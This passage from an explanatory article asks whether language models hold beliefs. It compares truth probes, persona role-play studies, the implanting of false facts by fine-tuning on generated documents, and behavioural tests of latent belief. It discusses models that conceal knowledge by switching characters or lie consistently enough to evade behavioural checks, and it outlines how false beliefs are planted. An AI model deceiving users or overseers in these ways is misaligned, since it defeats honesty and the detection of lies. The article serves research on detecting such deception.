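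They also leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. The network may be a neutral simulator in which only characters have goals, or it may have its own goals and play the Assistant to pursue them. In one test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin flip. Heads would mean the Assistant had to solve a puzzle about dice, and tails would mean it had to help poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. In variants of this test, the pretrained model typically gave each outcome about 50%. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected how the model continued the user's message, which is a reason not to read such probabilities as beliefs about the coin.

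Another of their examples shows why the Assistant's beliefs may not be enough. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, no character lies, even though the network contains the information the user asked for.

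### Truth probes while a model plays Darwin

Some researchers look for beliefs of the network itself, as distinct from those of any character it plays. They fit a linear probe to distinguish its activations for true statements from those for false ones, then apply it to new statements. If the probe detects what the network treats as true, its output should stay roughly the same when the model plays a role.

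Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin. For each one they collected false statements that the person would have accepted, for example that light waves travel through an invisible "aether". They put the probe's output on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also put a false claim into the model's mouth and challenged it, and asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. These are their results for Llama 3.3 70B:

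| Training | Change in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training on the character's outlook | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. Prompting a model to play a persona also changed its answers but had little effect on the probe's output. One would expect this if the network represented the truth separately from the character's opinions.

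But the probe may not detect truth. False claims that the personas would have accepted scored 0.43 after ordinary fine-tuning, only 0.05 higher than before. They therefore already scored well above typical false statements, perhaps because many people have written them down as true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear.

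### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to know the truth.
- Coherence: it gives consistent results for a statement, its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other statements.
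- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine what it writes.

The posteriors that researchers have decoded from small networks do well on accuracy, because probes recover them closely and an exact posterior is the best estimate the text allows. Andreas's probe was also accurate, but it tracked the author. A decoded posterior can therefore be an accurate belief about who is writing without being an accurate belief about the Earth.

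Accuracy on a set of test statements is also weak evidence that a probe detects truth. The statements have to be uncontroversial, so the probe may instead detect something that correlates with truth on them, such as being widely believed. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported probes that distinguished true from false statements with high accuracy, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included other negated sentences.

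Later work may explain part of this failure. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences without "not" at each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. Between layers 4 and 10, these probes misclassified almost every negated sentence, although they were nearly perfect on sentences without "not". In the middle layers, they classified both kinds correctly. The early probes probably detected something more superficial than truth, because the network had not yet accounted for the negation.

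A decoded posterior meets part of the coherence criterion too easily. If researchers use least squares to fit a linear probe with a constant term to posteriors that add up to 1, the probe's estimates will also add up to 1, whatever the activations contain. A posterior over three hidden states is also a very limited set of beliefs, since it gives a probability for "state 1 or state 2" but not for a combination with an unrelated fact. Models' stated probabilities often fail the wider tests of coherence described earlier. The latent posterior account is stricter than Herrmann and Levinstein's in one respect, though, because it requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule, whereas they leave open whether beliefs have to change consistently over time.

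Decoded posteriors do worst on uniformity. Researchers usually fit a new probe for each hidden variable, so success with one is little evidence of success with the next. Truth probes have made more progress. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a study of Llama-3.3-70B, found that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but missed lies told to please the user. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every dataset. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes detectable later in the network for arithmetic and counting than for simple facts, and that probes transfer much less well as statements take more steps to check. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) still described transfer between datasets as challenging.

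Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as partly a practical requirement. A network that tracked the truth in a different way for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation that an observer could read.

The best evidence that a model uses an encoded belief comes from the tiny networks of Mohammadpour and Franke, where changing the belief moved two predictions together almost as Bayes' rule requires. This criterion is harder to apply to a chatbot. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If someone changes its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it should recommend something else, such as holding up a newspaper. But the right change in behaviour depends on the model's goal, since an honest adviser and a deceptive one both need accurate beliefs but use them to give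 different advice.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Another approach is to give a model a new belief and see how far it spreads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible recent events, while others, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge. The paper compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the network's weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

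They then tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, defended it under pressure, and represented it internally like a true statement. For example, a model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use the higher temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs.

Editing the weights worked poorly. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on documents used the false fact widely and usually kept it, even when told that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, or when another model argued against it for four turns. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Training on documents was less reliable for the most implausible facts. A model trained on the false law of gravity applied it in physics problems but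 identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Standard truth probes classified most facts as true whether they were implanted by documents or stated in a persuasive prompt. Sturgeon and colleagues found that asking a model to play a persona had little effect on their probes. The two studies used different measures, but the contrast makes sense if a network treats an assertion about the world differently from an instruction to play someone who believes it.

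Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts and trained a new probe to distinguish true from false statements on every subject except one, which they used for testing. The probe still detected most of the false facts, missing only the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact. The generated documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have picked up traces of this.

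The documents imitated many kinds of writing, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. This variety made the facts spread further than training on paraphrases of a single description did. The flat-Earth example suggests that this is because one author who makes a strange claim may be mistaken, but the claim is more likely to be true if many apparently independent authors take it for granted. Variety may also help because the model sees the fact in more contexts, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

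### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder look for beliefs without examining the network at all. They ask whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, can predict its other answers about the same case. The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each:

- Medicine: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a short profile.
- Games: whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is secretly a werewolf.
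- Science: which of two conditions in a survey experiment will have the higher average result.

Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three were about how likely the event was, and 13 required a decision. Some decisions came in equivalent versions. For example, a model might be told to recommend screening if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Or it might have to decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. Or it might be offered a bet that gains four points if the patient is sick and loses one if not. Someone who wants the best average result should say yes to all three when the probability of disease is above 20%.

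The latent belief z is a number between 0 and 1 for each case. The chance that the model says yes to decision j is given by

log odds of yes = αⱼ + βⱼ × log (z / (1 − z)), with βⱼ > 0

Here αⱼ and βⱼ are constants for each type of decision, fitted on other cases. The average probability that the model states in words must equal z, and the 16 answers must be independent given z. Without these restrictions, a single real number could encode any pattern of answers.

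For the most capable of the nine models, Smolin and Wilder could predict the decisions from the three probability questions, or the reverse, well enough to put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing a second latent number didn't improve the predictions. When they fitted the constants on two domains and two versions of the decisions, they could still predict the third version in the third domain accurately. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

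Weaker models were much less predictable, and their fitted constants carried over poorly to new domains and new versions of the decisions. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent choice, whereas the wording made little difference in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder still think some of the weaker models have degrees of belief, because their answers to different versions rise and fall together even though the numbers don't match.

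Another experiment tested whether the belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. Two models each wrote several lines of reasoning about the same case and gave a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from which reasoning the model had written. A latent belief inferred after one line of reasoning still helped predict answers after another, but usually less well. So a model has a general tendency to judge a case in a certain way, and the text it writes can turn this into a more specific belief.

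### Predicting behaviour or finding its cause

Smolin and Wilder start from a philosophical view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. In a blog post, Wilder adds that the beliefs must also be roughly those a rational agent would form from the available information, because sufficiently strange beliefs could otherwise explain any behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this approach works for people, whose beliefs we inferred long before anyone could examine a brain. But they prefer to look inside language models, because models behave in fewer ways than people do and researchers can read and change every activation.

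A problem for the behavioural view is that a simple device can pass a behavioural test. A kidney-disease calculator that adds points for age, diabetes and high blood pressure could pass Smolin and Wilder's medical test with a single number per patient, but few people would say that it believes anything. The calculator would fail on questions about Werewolf, however, so results that carry over between domains are stronger evidence of belief. They are also indirect evidence about the network's internals, since a table of answers to every possible case would be far too large to fit in the network.

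A model that lies consistently is a harder problem. If it misstated the probability of disease and made all its decisions to match, z would be the false number and the predictions would still be excellent. The test also wouldn't show whose belief it had found. If a model were told to play a doctor who sees kidney disease everywhere, its 16 answers might also fit one number, but that number would describe the doctor's opinion of the patient.

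Looking inside the network can help with both cases, but a probe may detect a by-product of training instead of disbelief, as it may have done with the implanted facts. The two approaches can also disagree about the same system. Sturgeon and colleagues found that deeper character training made a model defend its persona's false claims most of the time, while the probe score moved only about an eighth of the way from false to true. This model has largely adopted the persona's beliefs on the behavioural view, but on the internal view it has mostly learned to argue for them.

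Which view to use depends on the purpose. A number that predicts a model's decisions is enough to forecast them, but accusing the model of lying requires evidence that its statement conflicts with something it uses as true elsewhere.

One experiment could combine the two approaches. Researchers could infer z for a patient from the model's answers, find activations that encode it, and change them. If all 16 answers shifted as a different z predicts, the estimate would be a cause of the model's behaviour as well as a summary of it. To test whether z is about the patient, researchers could repeat the questions in the voices of a cautious doctor and a sceptical one. If it is, the same z should predict both doctors' answers, and only their thresholds for acting should differ. One difficulty is that the models in Smolin and Wilder's study reasoned in writing before each answer, so the estimate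 may not exist anywhere in the network until the model has written part of its reasoning.
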